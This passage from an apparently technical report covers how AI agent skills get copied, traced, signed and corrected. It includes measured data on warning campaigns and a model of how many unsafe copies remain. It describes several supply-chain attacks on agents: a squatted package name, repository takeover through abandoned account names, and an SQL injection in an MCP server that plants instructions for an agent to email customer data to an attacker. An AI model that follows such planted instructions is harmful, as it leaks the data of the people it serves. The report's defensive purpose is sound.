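In their 690,500 copy events, He and colleagues looked for a pointer to the source that a later maintainer could follow, such as a web address, a repository name or a commit. They searched the commit message, any linked pull request or issue, and part of the copied text. Only 4.25% of events had such a pointer, and only 1.97% had one that identified the version.

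| Type of copy | Source recorded | Version recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware drivers | 21.9% | 20.5% |
| Vendored library | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Update between forks | 10.3% | 8.9% |
| Configuration files | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Small pieces of self-contained code | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The true share of copies with a recorded source is probably higher than 4.25%. When one of the researchers checked 50 events that the software had classed as undocumented, 12% had a usable pointer. If that held for all such events, the share would be about 15%. Six events are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest treating 4.25% as a minimum. The total also includes coincidental matches and generated files, which have no source to record. Leaving those out raises the share to about 5.5%, so most copies lack a recorded source under any of these estimates.

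Drivers do better because developers who carry fixes between versions of an operating system usually cite the original commit. Outside such work, people rarely record where a copy came from. Developers named a file's source in the commit message in only about 200 of the 690,500 events (0.03%). Records therefore seem to depend on a tool or an established routine, which is a good argument for having installers write them.

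Nobody has published a comparable rate for skills. In Gao and colleagues' samples, 16.1% of registry skills and 9.1% of skills in projects declared a licence. The catch-all `metadata` field, where an author might put a name or version, appeared in 13.1% of the registry skills and 10.4% of the project skills. People who adapt a skill sometimes delete its licence or its author's name. They changed such information in 17.6% of the altered copies, whereas developers changed it in 5.9% of the skills they had written for their own projects and later edited. Losing the author line can be serious because that line may be the best evidence of copying, as it was for the security-testing skill.

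### Specification, installers and registries

The Agent Skills specification has no field for a source, hash or signature, although tools can store their own entries under `metadata`. Some installers share a convention of using lock files, but these are not part of the standard.

People who install from the registry skills.sh use a program called Skills CLI, whose lock files have the same format as those in the example. According to Skills CLI's *Lock files*, the program erases a global lock file in an older format when it reads one, and users must reinstall their skills to get entries back. The new entries describe whatever version the source offers that day, not the one they had before.

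The other weakness is in the project file's hash. The program joins each file's name to its contents without a separator before hashing them, so a file called `a` that contains "bc" gives the same hash as a file called `ab` that contains "c". Two real skills are very unlikely to match by accident, but somebody who controls a source could create a match on purpose.

GitHub's installer, gh skill, writes the source repository, the branch or tag, and Git's hash of the source folder into the header of a skill's SKILL.md file (*Manage agent skills with GitHub CLI*, GitHub, April 2026). If somebody later copies the folder by hand, this record goes with it, whereas a lock file stays behind.

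Adding these lines also changes the file's hash, so a responder who searches by the original's hash will miss these copies unless the search ignores the header. GitHub's *gh skill publish* describes a command that strips the installer's lines before releasing a skill, so a republished skill loses its pointer to the source. GitHub's *gh skill install* describes an option to fetch the original when the program detects a republished skill, but this presumably depends on some trace of the original surviving.

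When a skill has no record of its source, GitHub's *gh skill update* prompts the user for the source, downloads the skill again from there and adds the missing record. This makes later updates possible, but the record will be wrong if the user misremembers the source, and the download overwrites the old version, which a responder might have wanted to examine. To check for updates, the program compares the hash in the skill's header with the source, not with the files on disk, so a match doesn't show that the copy is unedited.

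Anyone can also type a false source into the header, so a responder should download the version listed there and compare it with the copy before relying on the header.

Registries differ in how much evidence they provide of a skill's origin. ClawHub stores the skills it lists, while skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, send the installer to GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues report that skills.sh creates a listing when somebody installs a skill with its program and has usage reporting switched on. A listing there therefore shows that somebody installed the skill from that address, but the skill's author may not have published it there. Google Cloud's registry takes the licence, author and version from the skill's header, where whoever last edited the file could have changed them.

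### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anybody can check with the matching certificate. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signing a whole skill folder in a format called OpenSSF Model Signing. When the format is used for AI models, NVIDIA explains, the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. For a skill, the publisher saves the result in the folder as `skill.oms.sig`. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificate. In strict mode, the check fails if anybody has changed or added a file.

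A valid signature proves that the folder is the one NVIDIA signed. This is strong evidence of origin, even if a catalog copies the whole folder and keeps no other record of where it came from. But NVIDIA warns that signing does not prove a skill is safe, and recommends scanning and reviewing each one before signing it.

If react-modernization's author had signed the October 2025 version, every exact copy would have a valid signature and the wrong command. The signature would remain valid after the author corrected the original, because it does not show whether a newer version exists. It would also remain valid if an attacker claimed the name react-codeshift, because the package is outside the signed folder.

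A failed signature check shows only that the folder has changed, and either a translation or a planted payload will cause a failure. GitHub's installer probably would too, because it adds lines to SKILL.md before the check, which NVIDIA recommends running after installation. An attacker can also delete the signature, so a missing one is suspicious only if the user knows that the publisher signs its skills.

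The checking software can also have flaws. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces GitHub's notes for a release on 30 September that fixed `gh attestation verify`, a command that checks signed statements about how a file was produced. The command had compared only the beginning of the signer's identity, so a statement from a different automated workflow in the same repository could pass if that workflow's path began with the expected text.

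### Proposals for fuller records

Several researchers have proposed records that would show more than a matching hash does. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that a distributor issue each skill as a signed credential, which the agent's system checks during installation. The paper argues that this would prevent an agent from advertising abilities it lacks. That depends on the issuer checking the skill properly, because the signature shows only that the issuer vouched for it.

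*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes shipping each skill with machine-checkable evidence, so that the user's software can confirm what the skill's scripts are able to do without trusting the author. This could expose a script that exceeds its declared permissions. It would not necessarily help with react-modernization, because a skill with permission to run npm packages can still name the wrong one.

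*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a lock file that would list a skill's declared capabilities, the other skills it depends on, and its trust score on the day the entry was created. By default, only a critical finding would keep a skill out. The score could become misleading if a package or link in the skill later changed owners.

Other proposals adapt the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that lets people quickly check whether it contains a vulnerable one. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) calls for a version that declares each skill's subject area, the models it works with and the tools it can call. The agent's system would enforce this declaration when it loads the skill.

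*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) instead proposes recording, for each run of an agent, the skills involved, their sources and versions, and the decisions to use them. This record would help establish whether an agent loaded the flawed skill on a particular day, which a lock file can't show. But it requires stable identifiers for skills and versions, and somebody has to pay for collecting and connecting the evidence. This is still a design, so a responder in late 2026 is unlikely to find such a record for the copy at hand.

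### Recovering the origin from Git history

If nobody recorded where a copy came from, the best evidence is usually the history of the repository that holds it. The history shows when the file first appeared there, and any repository that already had the same version at that time is a possible source.

Seddik tested this approach on 1,534 folders for which an installer had recorded the source and date. In 94.6% of cases, the date reconstructed from Git was within seven days of the recorded date. In 99.1%, the recorded source had the skill before the copy appeared. But Seddik's rule for choosing among the earlier holders selected the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases.

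The true source was therefore almost always among the candidates, and the difficulty was choosing between them. The rule favours catalogs because it selects the earlier repository that held the most skills from the commit. Suppose a developer installs ten skills from ten authors and commits them together. If a large catalog already held all ten, the rule identifies the catalog as the source, even if the developer never visited it.

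A responder can use the results to choose which catalogs to check, but shouldn't rely on them to identify who wrote an unsafe line or where a particular owner got it. The dates are more dependable, though folders with installer records may not be typical. For example, a developer who copies by hand may keep a skill for weeks before committing it.

He and colleagues tried to identify the original project, not the nearest copy. They gave each candidate the score

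0.35*a* + 0.25*p* + 0.20*c* + 0.20*k* + 0.50*t*

and chose the highest. Here *a* is the similarity between the project owner's name and the name of the commit's author, *p* is popularity, and *c* is activity in issues and pull requests. The value of *k* is 1 if the project is on a list of known upstream sources and 0 if not. Older projects get a higher *t*, while a project created after the commit gets −1 because it cannot be the source.

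One of the researchers checked 502 of the resulting attributions and judged 89.5% correct. The score may not work as well on skills, because it favours popular and well-known projects, and stars are a very weak guide to which repositories supply skills. The two accuracy figures also measure different things, since developers often install a skill from somewhere other than its original project.

A responder with one copy to trace can use clues that neither method considers:

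1. Find the commit that added the skill, and hash the version it added. Later edits would prevent a match.
2. Look for that hash in the suspected source's history and in other repositories that held the skill earlier. If nothing matches, use a similarity search to find the closest version.
3. Check what else arrived in the same commit. An unusual script, a leftover folder name or an old author line may fit only one candidate.
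4. If several candidates remain, keep all of them. Naming the wrong repository could send the warning to somebody who never had the file.

Dates can help separate the candidates. If somebody added `npx react-codeshift` to a repository in March 2026, the text probably came from another copy, because the original no longer contained it. But Git takes its dates from the committer's computer, and people can change them or rewrite the history. Anomalous dates caused 11 of the roughly 53 errors in the check by He and colleagues. Another 25 occurred because the true source was missing from the archive, so no scoring rule could have found it.

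### Outdated copies and abandoned addresses

Recording a copy's source does little by itself to keep the copy up to date. He et al. found that documented copies were only marginally fresher at the time of copying than undocumented ones, with a difference of −0.03 on a scale where 0 means no difference. A randomly chosen documented copy would be fresher than a randomly chosen undocumented one about 51.5% of the time. The record is mainly useful for tracing the file later.

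The recorded address of a repository may later lead somewhere else. When a user renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the repository's old address to the new one. If another person registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name, the redirect ends and the old address leads to that person's files. GitHub retires the names of repositories that reach a certain number of downloads, but the names of less popular repositories remain available.

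Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over in this way. Skills.sh had 77 skills pointing to five of them, and SkillsDirectory had 44 pointing to the other two. The most popular of the 77 had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The total of 121 skills is a minimum, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. They registered the abandoned account names themselves to keep attackers out. They describe a risk and do not report any actual attacks.

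Broken addresses were far more common. The researchers found that 21,800 skills listed in the registries were no longer in the repositories their listings named. A responder who follows such a link won't find the skill, though older copies of it may still be in use.

A recorded hash makes a takeover easier to notice, because the files at the address will no longer match it if someone changes them. An ordinary update also causes a mismatch, however. Recording the commit gives better protection, because a new owner cannot realistically produce different files with the same commit hash. An installer that requests that commit should fail instead of fetching the attacker's version.

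Holzbauer and colleagues advised the affected registries to distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does, so that installations no longer depend on who controls a GitHub name. Hosting the skills does not keep out malicious uploads, as ClawHavoc showed. It also creates another copy, which can still contain a flaw after the author has fixed the original.

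## Warning the holders of copies and delivering the fix

A responder who has found the unsafe copies still has to get a correction to the people who hold them. Only 20.9% of skill copies take up a later change to their source. For the rest, either the owner has to hear about the problem and act, or the software that loads the skill has to block it. Researchers have measured responses to warnings mainly for websites and ordinary code, where a warning usually led fewer than one in seven recipients to make a repair. Applying those rates to copied skills takes some guesswork.

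### Whom each channel reaches

| Channel | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a registry | People about to install the skill from that registry | Anyone who already has it, and users of other registries and catalogs |
| Public advisory | People who read advisories, and tools that check projects against them | Owners who don't know they have a copy |
| Private message | The owner of one repository | Owners without a working address |
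| Automated pull request | Maintainers who still review changes | Abandoned repositories |
| Warning when somebody reads or loads the file | Whoever is about to copy or use it, even in a private project | People whose software doesn't make the check |

An installed skill is an ordinary folder of files, so removing its listing does not delete it. The exception is skills that Claude Code downloads from a claude.ai account, which it deletes when they are removed from the account. Removing a listing doesn't fully protect new users either, since other registries and catalogs may have their own copies, as happened with the malicious skill on skills.sh in July 2026.

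No one seems to have measured how long people keep using a skill after a registry removes it. The nearest evidence concerns a program that connects agents to Postgres databases. Anthropic deprecated it in July 2025 and archived it on GitHub, npm and Docker Hub. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in the program that let users run any database command despite a read-only restriction. In August, people and automated systems were still downloading the npm package 21,000 times a week, so labelling it as abandoned did not stop people from installing it. The figure is weak evidence about outright removal, because an archived package remains available. One project can also account for many downloads.

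### Large experiments with email

In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested warnings on more than 44,000 vulnerable websites for *Hey, You Have a Problem*. They divided the sites into five equal groups. For the first group, they wrote to standard addresses such as security@ and info@, and for the second, to the domain's registered owner. For the third, they asked the hosting company to pass the warning on, and for the fourth, they asked a body such as a national computer emergency response team. The fifth group received no warning. The researchers sent reminders every two weeks and kept checking whether the sites were still vulnerable.

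Most of the sites used versions of WordPress, a program for running websites, with known flaws that an update would fix. After about a month, 25.8% of the warned sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% of the control group. The warnings therefore added only 2.5 percentage points, and most of the improvement came from routine updates and from sites that closed or stopped using WordPress.

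A smaller set of popular sites had flaws that the researchers discovered themselves and for which no update existed. Warnings made much more difference for these sites. Of those warned, 12.6% were fixed, compared with 2.2% of the others. Nine of the fixes came from one repair to a script that all nine sites loaded from the same outside company. Copied skills are more like this second set, because a copy normally has no update channel.

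The main obstacle was getting anyone to read the reports. Recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 (5.8%). When someone opened a report, the site was later fixed about 40% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, close to the 2.5-point gain for WordPress. For half of the WordPress sites contacted through standard addresses, every email bounced. Intermediaries were not much better, and the five largest hosting companies, which were responsible for 2,082 of the sites, opened none of the reports.

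*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of notifying thousands of network operators. Writing directly to the registered contact, with the details in the message, worked best. Most recipients still did nothing, many of those who acted made only a partial repair, and repeating the warning did not help. Stock and colleagues likewise found that most of the effect came in the first week. A responder will probably gain more from a good first message than from a series of reminders.

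Later campaigns have had similar difficulties. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) describes emailing the operators of hundreds of thousands of domains about faulty mail settings. Two weeks later, 3.3% of the operators had corrected the errors. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), researchers sent 9,746 emails about passwords and access keys exposed on websites. More than half bounced. The researchers tried several addresses for each site and delivered at least one message to 68.5% of the sites, though some of those messages may have gone unread.

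### Reports to projects with copied code

Open-source projects are easier to contact because a responder can usually post an issue, a public message on the project's page. In the most relevant campaign, Akhoundali and colleagues warned GitHub projects about the copied file-server code with the `../` flaw. They first opened issues in 245 projects with fewer than 200 stars, leaving out the details and asking for a private way to send them. Seventy of these projects reacted.

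If the flaw was still there after 30 days, the researchers sent a pull request with a repair. GPT-4 had written the patches, which rejected any web request containing two dots. A program had checked that each patch blocked the attack without breaking the server. The researchers eventually limited the campaign to projects with more than five stars and a commit in the past year. Maintainers accepted 46 of the 433 pull requests and made their own repair in four more cases. They closed 24, and two maintainers mistook the report for spam.

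The team wrote privately to 31 more popular projects, of which 13 (42%) fixed the flaw. These projects differed from the others in size and the kind of report they received, so it isn't clear whether private contact explains the better result. With so few projects, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 59%.

Of the 464 projects that received full details, 63 (14%) made the repair. That is only 3.6% of the 1,756 projects in which the researchers had shown that the attack worked, because they never contacted most of the unpopular or unmaintained ones. They also did not send patches to forks, although one affected project had more than 5,200. The study had no control group, but this matters less than it would for WordPress, since most of the 63 projects merged the patch the researchers sent.

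Reports without a patch did worse. Verdi and colleagues opened 174 issues about insecure C++ snippets, each with an explanation, an example of an attack and advice on how to fix the code. Fifteen maintainers replied, and two said they had fixed it. Others may have done so without replying. One respondent asked for a pull request, and some of the maintainers whom Akhoundali and colleagues contacted also said they would accept a fix but had no time to write one, so sending a finished fix is probably worth the extra work.

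Some owners can't act on even a good report. Lefeuvre and colleagues notified maintainers in 127 cases where a fork lacked a security fix. The developers of Sony's Linux fork for its Xperia phones repaired it within days, but most of the maintainers who replied acknowledged the problem and said they lacked the resources to deal with it. *VulCoCo* describes maintainers who rejected or ignored fixes because nobody had shown them a working attack on their own project.

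That demand is harder to meet for an instruction, because an agent may follow it in one session and ignore it in the next. For react-modernization, a responder could show that npm had no package called react-codeshift and link to the commit that corrected the original. The pull request would change only a line or two, but the owner should still check it carefully, since an attacker could send an unsolicited "security fix" to a file that tells agents which programs to run.

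Projects differ in how they want people to report vulnerabilities. Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues (2025) examined 679 projects in *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* and found that email was still the main reporting method. Before posting anything in public, a responder should look for a SECURITY.md file, which often gives an address.

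### Pull requests from update tools

Maintainers accept updates much more readily from a tool they already use. GitHub's Dependabot reads a project's declared dependencies and opens a pull request when one needs a newer version. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined 35,411 pull requests in nf-core, a community that maintains software for scientific data analysis.

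| Author of the pull request | Merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 0.39 days |
| Renovate, another update tool | 98.5% | 0.43 days |
| Dependabot | 72.1% | 0.54 days |
| Other bots | 51.9% | 4.95 days |

These rates are far higher than in the `../` campaign, where 433 pull requests led to 50 repairs, but the comparison overstates the tools' advantage. The nf-core projects belong to an active community, and most of the updates were presumably routine. Maintainers who expect a tool's pull requests also have less reason to suspect spam.

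Too many requests can wear maintainers down. According to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025), Dependabot opened more than 75 million pull requests in 2022. GitHub has since stopped it from opening them in inactive repositories. This reduces unwanted messages, but a similar tool for skills with the same restriction would probably skip many old copies that somebody may still be using.

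Dependabot cannot help with a copied skill, because the project doesn't declare it as a dependency. He and colleagues propose scanning the copied files themselves for versions with known vulnerabilities. Such a tool could recognise an unedited copy of the old react-modernization by its hash and suggest the corrected version.

### Warnings where people read or load the file

Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that warns people before they copy insecure code. When someone opens a Stack Overflow post, the extension looks up the post and its code in a database of known vulnerable snippets. If it finds a match, it explains the danger and suggests a safer snippet from another post. Of the 15 maintainers who replied to the team's reports, 14 thought automatic warnings would be useful and seven wanted them in the browser. The extension was only a demonstration, and the team did not measure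 whether it changed what anyone copied.

Such a warning can prevent new copies but does nothing about existing ones. A check when an agent loads a skill could cover both. The agent's software would compare the skill with a list of known unsafe versions and stop loading the skill if it found a match. This check would work in private projects and abandoned repositories, and nobody would have to find the owner's address. If the software downloaded the whole list and compared the files locally, users would not have to reveal which skills they had.

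To catch edited copies, the software would also have to search for distinctive text such as `react-codeshift`, and somebody would have to review the matches. Whoever maintained the list could disable other people's skills, so owners would need a way to challenge mistakes.

For serious cases, the software should block the skill, not just show a warning. Warnings beside insecure Stack Overflow code did not deter many people, and when an agent works unattended, there may be nobody to read them. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a similar approach, in which a vulnerable resource stays in quarantine until somebody fixes it. They chose this approach because it had been hard in earlier campaigns to reach the right people and get them to act.

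### Public warnings and attackers

A public warning also tells attackers about the flaw, and if it names the affected projects, it gives them a list of targets. Akhoundali and colleagues avoided opening issues in popular projects because an attacker could have guessed the flaw from the projects they contacted. They acknowledge that their public pull requests still gave attackers time to act before maintainers merged the fix.

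Projects that use declared dependencies can reduce this risk by receiving the fix first. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 832 CVEs in software from Maven, the main package system for Java. Developers had fixed 361 (43%) silently, while the other 471 had a public report such as an issue or pull request. Downstream projects could adopt some fixes before the vulnerability appeared in the US government's public database.

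A silent fix to a skill would reach few of its copies, so the responder has to tell people, and the best time depends on the type of problem:

- If the responder can make every copy harmless at once, they should do that before publishing. Eriksen claimed the name react-codeshift, and the owner of a leaked credential can revoke it.
- If the skill is malicious, its author already knows what it does. Waiting mainly leaves users exposed, so the responder can warn them as soon as the registry has a report and the evidence is safe.
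- If a flaw is easy to exploit and the responder can't neutralise it, they should write privately to the owners of the main catalogs and popular copies first, and set a date for the public warning. The 30 days that Akhoundali and colleagues allowed is a reasonable starting point.

Private reporting can't continue indefinitely, because most holders of copies will never receive a private message.

### The SQLite server with no official fix

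All of this assumes that a corrected version exists. None does for one of Anthropic's reference servers for MCP, the common interface between agents and tools. The server lets agents work with SQLite databases. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that it inserts outside text directly into database commands, so an attacker can write text that the database executes as a command, a flaw known as SQL injection. Trend Micro demonstrates this with a customer-support system. The attacker submits a support request that plants a second, false one in the database. The false request contains instructions to email customer data to the attacker, and an agent that later reads it may follow them.

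Anthropic archived the repository on 29 May 2025, and Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic planned no patch, replying that the server was an archived demonstration and the flaw was out of scope. The project's documentation had described the code as not meant for production. *SQLite MCP Server*, the project's listing on PyPI, the main Python package registry, still describes it as archived, with no new releases expected.

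The number of vulnerable servers in use is unknown. By Trend Micro's count, people had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it. Trend Micro concludes that the code now exists in thousands of agents, but this doesn't follow from the count. Owners often leave a fork untouched after creating it, as with most of the forked skill repositories that Wu and colleagues studied, and some people may have forked the repository for other servers it contained.

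Without an official fix, each owner has to repair the code or switch to a version that somebody else maintains. Trend Micro published instructions for the repair, which mainly involves passing outside text to the database separately from the command. *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, announces a derived server that added such protection in September 2025, along with tests for SQL injection. Somebody also patched the Postgres server in a fork. But people who had copied the originals would have had to learn of these versions and decide whether to trust their authors.

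A responder in this position should choose or create a maintained version and include its address in every warning. Even without writing a patch, the owner of the archived project could help a great deal by adding the same address to the project's page. A final corrected release would help even more, because anyone who declared the package as a dependency could receive it as an ordinary update.

### An estimate for 1,000 copies

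The measured rates give a rough idea of how much a warning campaign would achieve. Suppose there are *N* = 1,000 unsafe copies of a skill and the author has corrected the source. Let *f* be the share of copies that follow the source, *d* the share that a search detects, *c* the share whose owners a message can reach, and *a* the share of those owners who act. The number still unsafe is

*N*(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*·*c*·*a*).

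| Factor | Value | Basis | Copies left if this factor alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, follow the source | 20.9% | Measured on copied skills, for edits of every kind | 0 |
| *d*, detected | 92.7% | Measured on a test set of skills; assumed for a real search | 715 |
| *c*, contactable | 68.5% | Measured on websites; assumed for skills | 688 |
| *a*, act | 14% | Measured on GitHub projects with the `../` flaw; assumed for skills | 289 |

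Of the 1,000 copies, 209 follow the source and 791 remain. The search finds about 733 of those, messages reach the owners of 502, and 70 of the owners act. That leaves

1,000 × 0.791 × (1 − 0.927 × 0.685 × 0.14) ≈ 721.

The follow rate matters most. Raising it by ten percentage points would leave 91 fewer unsafe copies. The same increase in the share of owners who act would leave 50 fewer, and the same increase in the share who can be contacted would leave 10 fewer. Perfect detection would leave only six fewer, so a responder who has already found most of the copies should put the remaining effort into getting owners to act.

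The estimate is slightly too pessimistic in one respect, because the 14% already accounts for maintainers who never saw the report, and multiplying it by 68.5% partly counts that failure twice. Setting *c* to 100% avoids this and leaves 688 copies. But the estimate may be too optimistic in another respect, because the 14% comes mostly from maintained projects, and the skill owners who ignored the correction at the source may be less responsive than average. If they acted only as often as the C++ maintainers who reported a repair (two in 174), 785 copies would remain. Even if they acted at the 42% rate achieved with popular projects, 580 copies would remain.

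If the source has no fix, as with the SQLite server, *f* is zero and 911 copies remain. A block in the agent's software could work much better than messaging owners. If it covered half of the 791 copies that had not followed the source, which is purely an assumption, about 400 would remain usable, and nobody would have needed to contact an owner.

### References in place of copies

The most effective way to raise the follow rate is probably to stop distributing skills as copies. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute versioned references instead. A project would name a source and a version, and an installer would fetch the files. This would give skills the update channel that declared dependencies already have.

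It would also let an attacker who took over the source reach every user. The danger depends on how the reference specifies the version.

| What the project holds | If the source publishes a fix | If an attacker takes over the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the latest version | The next fetch brings it | The next fetch brings the attacker's version |
| Reference to a tag, such as v1.2 | The user normally has to choose a new tag | The attacker may be able to move the tag to different files |
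| Reference to a commit | The user has to choose a new commit | The attacker can delete the files but not replace them |
| Copy | The owner has to notice and replace the file | The copy stays as it was |

Pinning means fixing a reference to one version. A project pinned to a commit is about as well protected from a takeover as one with a copy, and just as likely to keep an old flaw if nobody updates it. But unlike with a copy, a tool can read the reference, recognise an unsafe version and propose the corrected one. If owners accepted such proposals as often as nf-core accepted Dependabot's, *f* would be about 72% and the number of unsafe copies in the calculation would fall from 721 to 254. Many skills are in neglected repositories, so the real gain would be smaller.

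Delaying updates reduces the danger from a takeover. Dependabot has an option for this called cooldown, which *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines. Suppose 1,000 projects fetch a skill's latest version every day, and somebody discovers a malicious update after three days. By then, all 1,000 would have received it. If they had waited seven days before installing each new version, and the registry had withdrawn the update in that time, none would have.

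A week's delay also postpones security fixes, but a week is short compared with the median of 640 days for repairing copied code. The larger weakness is that a delay only helps if somebody examines the new version during that week. If every user waits, scanners and outside researchers have to find any problems. An attacker can also write a payload that stays inactive until the delay is over.

Urgent fixes should be able to skip the delay. The source's owner shouldn't decide alone what is urgent, because an attacker who controlled the source would label malicious updates as security fixes. A registry or another independent party could confirm that the new version addresses a real problem before tools offer it early.

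Someone still has to review each change, because an update can bring new commands along with a fix. A tool could highlight new commands, package names, web addresses and pre-approved permissions, which would make an edit from `jscodeshift` to `react-codeshift` easy to see. It would help less with a reworded sentence that tells the agent to ignore a failed certificate check. A user who approves every proposed change without reading it has little more protection than one who always fetches the latest version.

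For most skills, a reference pinned to a commit, with proposed updates and a short delay, is better than a copy. It keeps most of a copy's protection against a takeover and still lets users receive fixes. A copy makes sense for someone who has changed the skill substantially and intends to maintain it. It may also be necessary when the original author has stopped work, because an abandoned source won't be fixed.
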